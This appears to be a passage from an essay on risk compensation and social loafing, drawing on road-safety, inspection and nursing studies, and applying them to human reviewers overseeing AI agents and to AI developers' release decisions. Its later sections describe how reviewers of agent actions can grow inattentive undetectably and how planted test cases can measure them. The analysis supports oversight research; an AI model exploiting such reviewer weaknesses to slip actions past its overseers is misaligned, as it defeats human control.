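Whether layered safeguards are worth having depends largely on how much of the safety gain people usually give back. Researchers have tried to measure this on the roads since 1975, when Sam Peltzman concluded that American drivers had given back everything they gained from safer cars. His estimate has held up poorly. Some later estimates that are harder to dismiss range from slightly below zero to well above 100% of the gain.

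### Peltzman's projection

According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the US government began requiring several safety features in new cars in the mid to late 1960s, including seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Nobody could observe how many people would have died without these rules, so Peltzman had to project the number.

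*Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) describes a comparison of the deaths that occurred after the rules with the deaths an equation predicted. The equation was fitted to death rates from before the rules, using alcohol, youth, driving speed, income, the cost of an accident and a time trend. It was in logarithms, so a 1% rise in income, for example, always went with the same percentage change in deaths. The predictions came from putting the values for later years, up to 1972, into the equation.

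Peltzman wrote that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). But he found that the burden had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians, and that crashes causing only property damage had increased. That is what one would expect if protected drivers had sped up, because pedestrians got no added protection.

This method is very sensitive to errors in the projection. Suppose the rules should cut deaths by 20%, and 50,000 people actually die. If 50,000 would have died without the rules, the offset is 100%. If 55,000 would have died, the rules saved 5,000 of an expected 11,000 lives, and the offset is 55%. If 62,500 would have died, the offset is zero. Peltzman therefore had to predict how many people would have died on American roads without the rules to within a few percent, several years ahead, from half a dozen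 variables.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, called Peltzman's conclusions unwarranted and cited other data suggesting that the safety rules worked. Critics who re-examined Peltzman's data reported numerous errors and found that his model couldn't predict death rates even for years before the rules. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found that the rules had reduced deaths substantially, with little or no sign of an offset.

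Crandall and Graham, whose 1984 study Vrolix summarizes, extended the series to 1981 and added variables that Peltzman had left out, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars.

Robertson later avoided the projection by comparing cars built under the federal standards with cars built before them. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. The regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the opposite of Peltzman's finding. One weakness of this design is that the unregulated cars were also the oldest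 on the road in any given year, so Robertson had to use statistical adjustment to separate the effect of the standards from the effect of worn brakes and tires.

A full offset for these rules now looks very unlikely. It is less clear whether drivers gave back a little of the safety gain, since Crandall and Graham found some harm to pedestrians and Robertson found none. Peltzman himself made a milder claim in a second 1975 work, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, where he thought the evidence was broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

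### Seat belts

Seat-belt laws make a better test, because each takes effect on a known date and researchers know roughly how well belts protect people. Vrolix cites estimates that wearing a belt cuts the chance of death by 40% to 50% for people in the front seats. If belts make drivers careless, most of the resulting harm should be to people outside the car.

Britain made belts compulsory on January 31, 1983. Harvey and Durbin studied monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984, allowing for season, traffic and petrol prices, and found a 23% fall among car drivers. Deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They didn't rule out risk compensation, but thought that something else might explain the rise. (The fall among drivers has a rival explanation too, because Britain introduced breath tests for alcohol at around the same time.)

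Evans and Graham pooled data from all 50 American states for 1975 to 1987. Seat belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%, close to what engineers predicted. But in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for another offense, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

The 8% reduction outweighs those increases because far more people die inside cars than outside them. Take an invented but realistic mix of 100 road deaths, with 75 car occupants, 15 pedestrians, 8 motorcyclists and 2 cyclists. The law saves 6 occupants but leads to about 1.9 more deaths among people outside cars, whom the belt doesn't protect, so the offset is about 31%.

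Researchers who watched drivers directly mostly found less compensation than this. Newfoundland's belt law raised belt use from 16% to 77%, while use in Nova Scotia, which had no law, hardly changed. Observers measured speed, following distance, turns across traffic and stopping at amber lights in both provinces, before and after the law. Driving changed in much the same way in both, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways once they had to wear belts. Cohen and Einav (2003), who studied American belt laws, found no evidence that wearing belts significantly changes how people drive, and concluded that the laws clearly save lives.

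Two experiments in Vrolix's review did find that people drove faster after putting on a seat belt. Streff and Geller found this among people who began driving a go-kart around a track without a belt and then put one on. Janssen found it among Dutch drivers who didn't normally wear belts but were asked to wear them on a 105-kilometer freeway route. In a follow-up, they were also more inclined to drive close to the car in front. Both experiments compared the same drivers with and without belts, which removes most differences between people. But people may drive differently on a go-kart track than on a road, and drivers who don't normally wear belts may not be typical.

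Analysts can also overestimate the offset because the last people to buckle up tend to be the ones most likely to crash, so a law may raise belt use less among the people who need it most. Suppose half of all unbelted drivers obey a new law, but they would have accounted for only 30 of every 100 deaths among unbelted drivers. If belts prevent 45% of deaths, the law saves 13.5 lives. An analyst who assumed that all unbelted drivers faced the same risk would expect it to save 22.5, and would report an offset of 40% even though nobody had changed how they drove.

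Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from a traffic safety textbook, allows for this selection and finds that belt laws prevent about as many deaths as expected. The chapter puts the offset between −20% and 10%. A negative offset would mean that people drive more carefully when belted, which might happen because fastening the belt reminds them that cars crash. The range is partly the author's judgment, but it fits the Newfoundland observations better than Peltzman's theory does.

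### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes are the best-known case of a safety device whose benefit people gave back by taking more risks. The brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can brake hard and still steer. They work very well on test tracks, and one analysis of German crashes predicted that they would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

The evidence comes mainly from Munich. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) report in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?* that they randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without the new brakes. Vrolix says the cabs were otherwise identical. Random assignment matters because cautious people may be more likely to buy safety equipment, and so may people who like to drive fast. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied how the drivers drove in 1985 and 1986.

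Cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than cabs without them, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced someone to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of data, they had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions.

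Accident counts are too noisy to show that the offset was exactly 100%. A study needs roughly 600 to 1,400 crashes in each group to detect a fall of 10% to 15% four times out of five. The accidents may also have become milder. According to the textbook chapter, the crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so the brakes still reduced harm, though by less than expected. But Vrolix reports no difference in severity in the later year.

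The measurements of driving behavior are more persuasive than the accident counts. Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis between Oslo and its airport and found that cabs with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. At 90 kilometers an hour, that is 15 meters closer.

A study of ordinary American drivers found no clear sign that anti-lock brakes made them drive less carefully. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent people instrumented cars for two months, with anti-lock brakes for one month and without them for the other. The brakes had no significant effect on speed, acceleration, steering, following distance, lane changes or overtaking. The instruments did detect the expected differences between younger and older drivers, so they were sensitive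 enough to pick up some differences in behavior. However, the study used only six cars, and a month may be too short for habits to change.

One reason for the contrast could be that many American drivers knew little about anti-lock brakes. In a 1998 telephone survey that Mazzae and colleagues describe, many couldn't say what the brakes did or whether their own car had them. Munich's taxi drivers used the brakes all day and had plenty of opportunity to learn what they did. In an earlier test-track experiment, people who heard an explanation of the brakes' benefits and practiced using them drove faster, accelerated harder and braked later than a control group.

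American crash statistics had seemed to show that the safety gain from anti-lock brakes was almost completely offset. Cars with them had 24% fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road. Compensation is only one possible cause. Some drivers misunderstood the pulsing brake pedal and reacted wrongly. When researchers repeated the analysis in 2000, partly with newer vehicles, the brakes seemed to help with almost every type of crash, including running off the road. If drivers had been deliberately trading safety for speed, the offset shouldn't have faded.

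Evans and Gerrish found that a safety gain can be offset even when drivers don't change their behavior. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the vehicle in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The likely explanation is that they stopped faster than the cars behind them could.

### Driver assistance

Adaptive cruise control protects drivers by keeping a set distance from the car in front, but it also takes over part of their job. The resulting risk comes more from drivers paying less attention than from their driving faster.

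Vrolix describes several small experiments. In a simulator study by Nilsson, drivers using the system hit a stationary queue more often than unassisted drivers did. They knew the system couldn't handle such a queue, but seem to have expected it to cope anyway. When Stanton and colleagues made the system fail, 4 of 12 drivers ran into the car ahead. Rudin-Brown and Parker asked 18 drivers on a closed track to respond to the brake lights of the car in front. The drivers responded within a safe time about 33% less often with the system on. Nobody can calculate an offset from these results, because each researcher staged the one situation in which the system doesn't help and left out the crashes it would have prevented.

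Automatic emergency braking has done better in ordinary use. UDV, the accident research arm of the German insurers, cites American insurance studies from 2020, 2021 and 2025 in which cars with the system had considerably fewer losses, regardless of manufacturer. These studies don't show the size of the offset either, because they don't separate what the brakes should have prevented from what drivers gave back, but they make a full offset hard to believe. Most drivers rarely feel emergency braking working because it acts only in the last moment before a crash, whereas cruise control works all the time and drivers get used to relying on it.

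### Helmets, masks and HIV drugs

Helmet research is inconclusive. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) reviews studies in which helmets didn't affect cyclists' speed, others in which men rode faster with helmets but women didn't, and a meta-analysis in which helmets reduced injuries, with little evidence of harm.

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and measured their risk taking in a laboratory. Those in helmets took more risks, although a helmet couldn't protect them from anything in the task. Peltzman's driver, who takes more risks because he is better protected, would not do this. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind, and that this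 made people bolder in general. If so, other reminders of safety might have the same effect, but the experiment measured only laboratory choices and doesn't show how many injuries would follow.

*People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, though this offset at most part of the mask's protection. Another study from the pandemic, described by COSSA (2023), an American consortium of social science associations, found that people who chose to wear masks outdoors kept further away from others. The findings are compatible because the first is about how people react to someone else's mask and the second is about the wearers. COSSA's explanation is that people who choose a safety measure become more cautious in other ways, whereas imposed measures provoke compensation. It's at least as likely that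 cautious people both wear masks and keep their distance.

Doctors similarly worried that people taking PrEP, drugs that prevent HIV infection, would stop using condoms. *Give PrEP a chance* argues that this worry confuses compensation, in which people accept more risk in return for some benefit, with disinhibition, in which they stop restraining themselves, as a drunk person might, without calculating that it is now safe to take risks. Evidence on HIV prevention overall is mixed. Across 15 studies of circumcision, which lowers the risk of infection, circumcised men who have sex with men were no more likely to skip condoms or have several partners.

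How much compensation matters also depends on how good the protection is, because the same increase in risk-taking cancels a much larger share of the benefit when a safeguard is weak. If a drug blocks 90% of infections and a user doubles his exposure, his risk still falls by 80%, so he loses only 11% of the drug's benefit. He would need ten times the exposure to return to his original risk. If a measure blocks only 20% of infections, a 25% increase in exposure cancels the entire benefit.

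### From doors to crosswalks

The textbook chapter sorts safety measures by how much of their expected benefit they delivered. Steel beams inside car doors are at one end. Their offset, the share of the gain that drivers give back, is near zero because hardly any driver knows the beams are there. Improvements to a car's performance tend to fall in the middle. In one experiment, drivers chose when to pull out in front of an approaching car. Extra acceleration added 0.50 seconds to their safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, an offset of 74%.

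Painted crosswalks are at the other end. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 marked crosswalks and 31 in 400 unmarked ones. More people used the marked crosswalks, but even allowing for that, the rate was about twice as high. Pedestrians apparently trusted the paint more than approaching drivers respected it. (If engineers painted the more dangerous crossings first, some of the difference was there beforehand.)

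| Measure and study | Design | Main result | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety rules, Peltzman | Projection from earlier death rates | No fall in total deaths | About 100% |
| US car safety rules, Crandall and Graham | Longer series, more variables | Gains in cars far exceed losses outside | Above 0%, well below 100% |
| US car safety rules, Robertson | Comparison of cars in fatal crashes | Fewer deaths inside and outside cars | Not estimable, no sign of any |
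| Seat-belt laws, Evans and Graham | 50 states over 13 years | Fewer occupants killed, more people outside cars | About 31%, with an assumed mix of deaths |
| Seat-belt laws, Science Serving Society | Review | Savings close to expectations | −20% to 10% |
| Anti-lock brakes, Aschenbrenner and Biehl | Random assignment of taxis | Similar accident rates, riskier driving | Near 100% for accidents, perhaps less for harm |
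| Anti-lock brakes, Mazzae and colleagues | Same drivers with and without | No change in driving | Not estimable, no sign of any |
| Faster acceleration | Experiment on private roads | Drivers accepted shorter gaps | 74% |
| Painted crosswalks | Five years of observation | Twice the rate of pedestrians hit | Above 100% |
| Adaptive cruise control | Simulators and test tracks | Slower reactions, more staged crashes | Not estimable |
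| Face masks | Distance from a masked person | People stood closer | Below 100% |
| Bicycle helmets, Gamble and Walker | Laboratory experiment | More risk taking | Not estimable |

### Is the offset always 100%?

Where researchers have found compensation, it has generally offset less than half of the expected gain. Wilde's theory requires an offset near 100% in the long run for every measure that doesn't change people's target level of risk. Evans and Graham rejected the theory because belt laws saved about as many occupants as engineers had predicted, and according to the textbook chapter, a full offset for belts is ruled out beyond doubt. The crosswalk results also count against the theory, since people who kept to a target wouldn't end up at twice the risk unless they had badly misjudged the danger.

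Some evidence supports Wilde. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, road deaths fell sharply at first because drivers were nervous. Vrolix reports that accident rates returned to their old level within about a year. This shows that people respond to the danger they perceive, but the rates would also have returned to that level if drivers had no target level of risk and simply got used to the new side.

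A simulator experiment tested the theory more directly. Twenty-four people drove under either a high or a low speed limit, and lost either 50 cents or $2 for each accident. The higher speed limit made them drive faster but didn't change how often they crashed, while the larger penalty reduced crashes without slowing them down. These results matched Wilde's prediction that rules about particular behavior achieve little and that changing what people stand to lose achieves a lot. But the sessions lasted ten minutes and nobody could get hurt.

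Defenders of the theory can always reply that an apparent exception lowered people's target level of risk. As Vrolix notes, Wilde never explained how to measure that target, so this reply is hard to refute but also weak. American road deaths per person fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012. If a falling target explains that drop, safety measures can coexist with very large reductions in harm, and the theory gives no reason to avoid them.

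### What makes people compensate

Vrolix sets out four conditions that Hedlund proposed in 2000 for when people compensate for a safety measure. They must notice the measure, be affected by it, have a motive to change their behavior, and be free to do so.

These conditions account for much of the pattern. Drivers don't notice door beams, while taxi drivers noticed their brakes, gained time by using them and worked without anyone watching. It also helps to explain why several researchers have found more compensation for devices that prevent crashes than for devices that make crashes less harmful. A driver feels better brakes every day, but an airbag gives no sign of itself until he needs it. (Some insurance data suggest that people did drive cars with airbags more aggressively, but the results varied from year to year.)

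Hedlund based his conditions on studies like these, so their fit with the results is not an independent test. Gamble and Walker's participants are an exception, since they took more risks without realizing they had any protection. The conditions also don't predict how large an offset will be.

Applying these four conditions to AI is an inference, because none of this research involved AI companies or their customers. A developer appears to meet all four. It notices its safeguards because it built them. They affect it because, under its own policy, they may determine whether it can release a model. Revenue and competition give it a motive to compensate, and it is fairly free to do so wherever the main constraint is a policy it can rewrite. Based on the road research, one would therefore expect some compensation by developers.

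AI developers can judge their safeguards against rare catastrophes only from test results, whereas taxi drivers learn how well their brakes work by using them. Developers' confidence could therefore be as poorly matched to their actual protection as that of pedestrians using a painted crosswalk.

Deployers vary more. A company that builds a homework app on someone else's model may not notice when the provider improves a filter, and then it can't respond. If the provider advertises the filter, the deployer has a reason to notice, because it can save money by leaving out its own. How free it is to do this depends on the business. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and professional rules, while a two-person startup may have little to satisfy beyond the provider's terms of use.

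Ordinary users notice a refusal but not the monitoring behind it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine at home is affected by its safeguards, has a motive to skip checking the answer because checking is tedious, and is free to skip it. An employee whose manager requires a second source has less freedom. The closest road comparison for these users is probably cruise control, where drivers knew the system's limits and stopped paying attention anyway. People who want to misuse a model don't fit the theory, because its safeguards protect others from them and give them no safety gain of their own to give back.

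Developers could make users and deployers compensate less by choosing safeguards that those groups don't notice, much as carmakers put beams inside doors. Developers can't hide safeguards from themselves, but outsiders could reduce their motive or freedom to take more risk, for example by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause or by setting release rules that companies can't rewrite.

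## Does a second checker make the first less careful?

Like drivers, the people behind layered safeguards respond to their own protection, but they also respond to one another. In several experiments, people checked less when they knew someone else was checking too. But people who expected feedback on their individual results checked about as carefully as people working alone. Pairs sometimes caught more than a single person did, even when one of the two had eased off.

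### Shouting alone and together

Psychologists call this kind of shirking social loafing. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked groups of six male students to clap and cheer as loudly as they could. Pairs made only 71% as much noise as their members' solo efforts combined, and groups of six made 40%. Laziness explains only part of that loss, because people who shout together are slightly out of time and their sound waves partly cancel out.

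To separate the two causes, the researchers blindfolded students and gave them headphones that played a recording of six people shouting. They could then tell a student that others were shouting with him when he was shouting alone. Students who believed they had one partner shouted at 82% of their solo intensity, and those who believed they had five shouted at 74%. Reduced effort explained about half of the loss in real groups.

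Nobody could tell how much noise each student in a group made, so nobody could blame a student for slacking or credit one for trying. Latane and colleagues predicted that loafing would stop if organizers could identify and reward each person's output, but they did not test this. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarizes later research that supports the prediction. People loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, and also when a coworker performs well or when their work duplicates someone else's. Redundant checkers duplicate each other's work by design, so we would expect them to be especially prone to loafing.

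The shouting results have another possible explanation. Each student shouted both alone and in groups, so he may have saved his strength for the trials in which his own score counted. Someone who reviews AI output alongside other work could do the same.

Two people who each shout at 82% of full strength still make more noise than one person shouting at full strength. But a second checker helps only by catching what the first one missed. Researchers therefore have to measure the pair's combined result, as well as each person's effort, to know whether loafing cancels the benefit of adding a second checker.

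### Two people watching one machine

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, reports a 2016 experiment in a simulated chemical plant control room. The 36 participants, nearly all students, did mental arithmetic and operated valves while monitoring an automated system that diagnosed problems in reaction chambers. They could check each diagnosis by clicking to reveal two readings. Some worked alone. The researchers told the others that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, and that only the pair's joint performance would count.

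People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, or 78%, while people with a partner checked 85, or 59%. This drop is close to the one Sagan assumed for a nuclear guard who gets a partner. Between them, the two members of a pair checked 125 diagnoses on average, or 87%.

The pairs' lead over single people was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person. Judging by their averages, loafing cancelled about half of the expected gain. Two people who each checked 78% of the diagnoses independently would have covered about 95% between them, but the pairs covered 87%. The experiment was too small to rule out that loafing cancelled the whole gain.

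However, the pairs did better than people working alone mainly in the first eight minutes. After that, the people working alone improved while those with partners checked slightly less, and for most of the remaining 40 minutes there was almost no difference. The automated system never made a mistake, so the experiment counted how often people checked, not how many failures they caught.

In 2007, Domeinski and colleagues found the same drop in individual checking in a similar simulation. According to Cymek and colleagues, people with partners in such experiments were also more likely to overlook failures. But Domeinski's team did not compare a pair's combined performance with one person's, and people working alone did so well that pairs had little room to do better.

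Cymek did make that comparison in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), which reports two experiments with a similar mixture of tasks. When paired people believed that only the team's performance would be evaluated, each caught 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair did no better than one person. Other pairs expected individual feedback after the experiment. Their members monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and these pairs did better than one person. This fits Cheng's account of shirking, in which checkers are less careful because they share a single penalty.

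A second person can still help even if each partner catches 25% fewer failures than they would alone. If partners miss failures independently, the pair loses its advantage only if a person working alone would catch at least 89% of failures. Cymek's pairs may have done no better than single people because single people were already very good, because partners tended to miss the same failures, or because the experiments were too small to detect a modest advantage.

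### Checking after someone else

Two people often check the same thing one after the other, as when two radiologists read the same mammogram. Cymek's 2024 experiments simulated this with noisy images in which people had to find the letter E and ignore the letter F. One image in ten contained an E. The frame around the images changed color if people took too long, which put them under slight time pressure.

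In the first experiment, with 60 people, neither inspector in a pair saw the other's marks. Individually, inspectors in pairs searched as long as people working alone and found at least as many targets. On average, a person working alone found 3.58 of the nine targets in each block of images, and a pair together found 6.38, or 71%. This is slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people who each performed like those working alone.

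In the second experiment, with 57 people, Cymek scripted the marks that supposedly came from the later inspector's partner. The marks were perfect for three quarters of the session and then stopped, which left nine targets unmarked. Later inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for those who went first and knew that someone would see their marks. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from either group. They found an average of 3.21 of the nine unmarked targets, while pairs found 6.06.

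The pair's score in this experiment is somewhat artificial because Cymek combined the results of people who had gone first with those of people who had seen the scripted marks. The real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets, and a partner who could see that might have worked harder.

Other experiments suggest that this happens. In one that Cymek describes, people checking a document after somebody else spent less time and missed more errors if the earlier checker had been highly reliable, but not if that checker had been less reliable. In another, researchers told some people that they would be inspecting images of a copper part after a highly experienced colleague. These people found as many flaws as those who weren't told this, probably because the colleague found only 66% of the flaws and they could see that he needed help.

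A reliable machine may have the same effect as a reliable colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. About half worked alone. The rest saw marks that supposedly came from a robot arm they had earlier watched moving over some boards. The marks covered every defect in the first three quarters of the session but missed 5 of the last 24.

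People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. The evidence for this difference is not strong, since the reported p-value of .029 seems to come from a one-sided test and would roughly double in a two-sided one. Those who worked after the robot searched for as long, uncovered as much of each board, and reported as much effort and responsibility as those who worked alone, so tracking only inspection time would not have revealed the difference. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people looked at the defects they missed without taking them in, as pilots sometimes do with cockpit displays.

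A person working with the robot still did much better than a person alone. If people left the robot's correct marks in place, the pair found about 94.3 of the 96 defects, or 98%, while a person alone found about 80%. But if people had stayed as attentive as those working alone, the pair would have missed only 0.8 defects instead of 1.7. Inattention reduced what the person could have added to the robot's work by 22%, but it more than doubled the number of missed defects.

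| Experiment | What checkers knew | Change in each person's checking | Did two beat one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant, Cymek and colleagues | A partner is monitoring too, and only the joint result counts | 25% fewer checks | 87% against 78%, not significant |
| Automation failures, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* | A partner is monitoring too, and only the joint result counts | 25% fewer failures caught | No |
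| Automation failures, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* | A partner is monitoring too, but each person will get feedback | About the same as alone | Yes |
| Letters in images, Cymek | Another person inspects, and nobody sees the other's marks | No loss | Yes, 71% against 40% |
| Letters in images, Cymek | The later inspector sees the earlier marks | No significant loss compared with working alone | Yes, 67% against 36% |
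| Circuit boards, Cymek and colleagues | A reliable robot has already marked the boards | 22% fewer of the robot's misses found | Yes, about 98% against 80% |

### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research on this practice in 2020, and later papers disagree about what they concluded. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* reports that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, does not reduce errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that there is insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. The second summary fits the research better, because most of the studies that compared single and double checks did not define an independent check or measure how often nurses made one.

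The few available figures suggest a modest benefit. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is 29% fewer errors, or one error avoided for roughly every 1,160 extra checks. The researchers who ran the study doubted that the difference mattered much to patients. In the intensive care study, double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of a missed dose, but the double-checked prescriptions may have differed from the others in other ways.

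A second nurse can catch the first one's mistake only if she works out the answer for herself. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, reports that checks range from independent ones to "primed" ones, where a nurse might hold up a syringe and ask, "This is five milligrams, isn't it?" Both kinds look identical in the patient's record once two nurses have signed.

Simulations show that staff can skip most of a double check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, researchers planted errors and hazards in a mock-up of opioid treatment. Hospital staff noticed or avoided a median of 6 of the 8, but completed a median of 1 of the 7 steps in the double check. Almost half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other step.

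Even a completed check can fail. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that staff made before the double check and could still have caught. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. The students who looked straight at a defect on a circuit board missed it in a similar way, although nurses in a resuscitation are under far more pressure.

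None of this shows that nurses become careless because a colleague will check their work. The obstacles listed in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* include frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Only one, a belief that the check isn't necessary, looks much like loafing. To measure loafing, researchers would have to count the mistakes nurses make while preparing medicines, before anyone checks the work, and see whether nurses make more when a second check will follow.

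### People checking AI

A person who reviews an AI system's work can rely too much on the system or on the other safeguards around it. Automation researchers call overreliance on the system complacency, and it can affect someone who works alone. Adding another reviewer is a common remedy, but it can lead the reviewers to rely too much on each other.

The circuit-board experiment mainly tests reliance on the machine, since people either inspected boards after a reliable robot had or worked without help. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* is closer to the question of layered safeguards. All its participants monitored an automated system, but only some knew that someone else was monitoring it too. Those who knew caught fewer failures, unless they expected individual feedback. Cymek describes two earlier aviation studies in which two-person crews noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals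 did, though neither study measured effort.

It takes some guesswork to apply these results to people who review a language model's answers or approve an AI agent's actions. Most participants in the Berlin experiments were students who had just learned a simple task, and the machine gave them a short diagnosis or a red box. An AI agent can give a fluent explanation of why its action is safe, which may make a reviewer more complacent. But a professional who has seen agents make serious mistakes may be more suspicious than a student who has just watched a robot get everything right. Cymek thinks people could loaf more in real workplaces than in a laboratory, where they assume researchers are watching.

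A company could easily fail to notice that its reviewers had stopped paying attention. Suppose an automated filter blocks so many of an agent's harmful actions that only 1 in 10,000 actions reaching a human reviewer is harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 9,999 of every 10,000 actions, just one fewer than a reviewer who approves everything without reading. The company can't tell the two apart by their approval rates, and measuring the time spent on each action won't help if a reviewer looks at each one without paying attention.

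Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can legitimize flawed systems. If the law lets an agency use an unreliable algorithm as long as a person approves each decision, the agency may adopt one it couldn't otherwise defend. People affected by its decisions may also object less because they believe someone is checking them properly. On this account, the harm comes from using the system at all, so it can occur even when a careful reviewer is unable to spot the errors.

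Defenders of oversight can reply that an imperfect reviewer still catches some errors, as the students did after the robot. Whether that answers Green depends on what the agency would have done without the review requirement. Suppose caseworkers who decide 1,000 benefit claims by themselves get 60 wrong. An algorithm gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer corrects 30, which leaves 70. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the reviewer reduces the errors from 100 to 70. But if it would have kept the caseworkers, the requirement has raised the errors from 60 to 70 by making the algorithm acceptable.

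In this example, the new system beats the old one only if the reviewer corrects more than 40 of the algorithm's 100 errors. A law could require the agency to show that its reviewer meets this threshold before it adopts the algorithm, instead of only requiring it to have a reviewer. The same test would suit an AI developer that justifies giving an agent more freedom on the grounds that a person approves its actions.

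### What keeps checkers careful

Feeling responsible for a check may not be enough to prevent loafing. In the chemical-plant experiment, people with partners knew they weren't solely responsible for monitoring, but they reported feeling about as motivated and as liable for the result as people working alone. They still checked 25% less. Cymek suggests emphasizing individual accountability, and an obvious way to do that is to make one person responsible for each check. This would probably work better if someone also reviewed what that person had caught and missed.

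Individual feedback has better support, since merely expecting it restored both individual effort and the pair's advantage in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. In a workplace, people would presumably stop expecting feedback if none ever came.

Reviewers can get feedback only if somebody knows the right answers, and with rare dangers there may be few real cases to learn from. Planting errors solves this problem. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of baggage, partly because people who rarely find a target tend to miss it when it does appear. An AI company could do the same with harmful actions. If a reviewer sees 500 actions a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, she sees a harmful one about once every 20 working days. Planting five a day would give her 100 test cases in that time. If she caught 80 of them, the company would know that her catch rate for such cases was about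 80%, give or take 8 percentage points.

As with staged attacks, that figure will be too high if the planted cases are cruder than real ones, or if reviewers learn to recognize them. Companies would also have to make sure a planted action couldn't take effect if a reviewer approved it.

The evidence is mixed on whether to hide one checker's findings from the next. Hiding them prevents a reviewer from simply confirming what she sees, and in Cymek's earlier work on chemical quality control, people loafed substantially only when they could see a reliable partner's ratings. But pairs in that work still caught more defects than individuals, and in the image experiments pairs found almost the same number of targets whether or not they could see earlier marks. Cymek also cites a Dutch study of mammograms in which independent readings detected slightly more cancers but also raised slightly more false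 alarms. A reasonable compromise for an AI company might be to have the reviewer record her own judgment before she sees what the automated monitor flagged.

For training, Cymek recommends that new inspectors see the marks of a colleague who is good but not perfect. They can learn from the correct marks and discover that their own work adds something. New AI reviewers could practice on cases where the filter failed, so they don't start out believing it catches everything.

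Workload may matter as much as any of this. In the Berlin experiments, the large losses of effort came when people were doing several tasks at once. Cymek found no significant loss, compared with working alone, when people only had images to inspect. She points out that the experiments differed in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't prove that the extra tasks caused the loafing. But an employee who approves an agent's actions in between her own work is in much the same position as the students who had valves to operate, unlike one whose only job is to review those actions.

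## Does visible safety work lead organizations to take more risk?

A company can take bigger risks because it has careful reviewers. Its managers might do so because other people would bear most of the damage from a disaster (moral hazard), or because they feel that their good work on safety has earned them some leeway (moral licensing). The evidence for moral hazard is much stronger, although hardly any of it comes from AI companies.

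### A gamble with other people's money

Suppose a firm would gain $200 million by releasing a model. A disaster would cost $10 billion, of which the firm would bear 10%, or $1 billion. If the firm believes the chance of disaster is 25%, its expected loss is $250 million, so it holds the model back. Then it adds safeguards and comes to believe the chance is 15%. Its expected loss falls to $150 million, and it releases the model.

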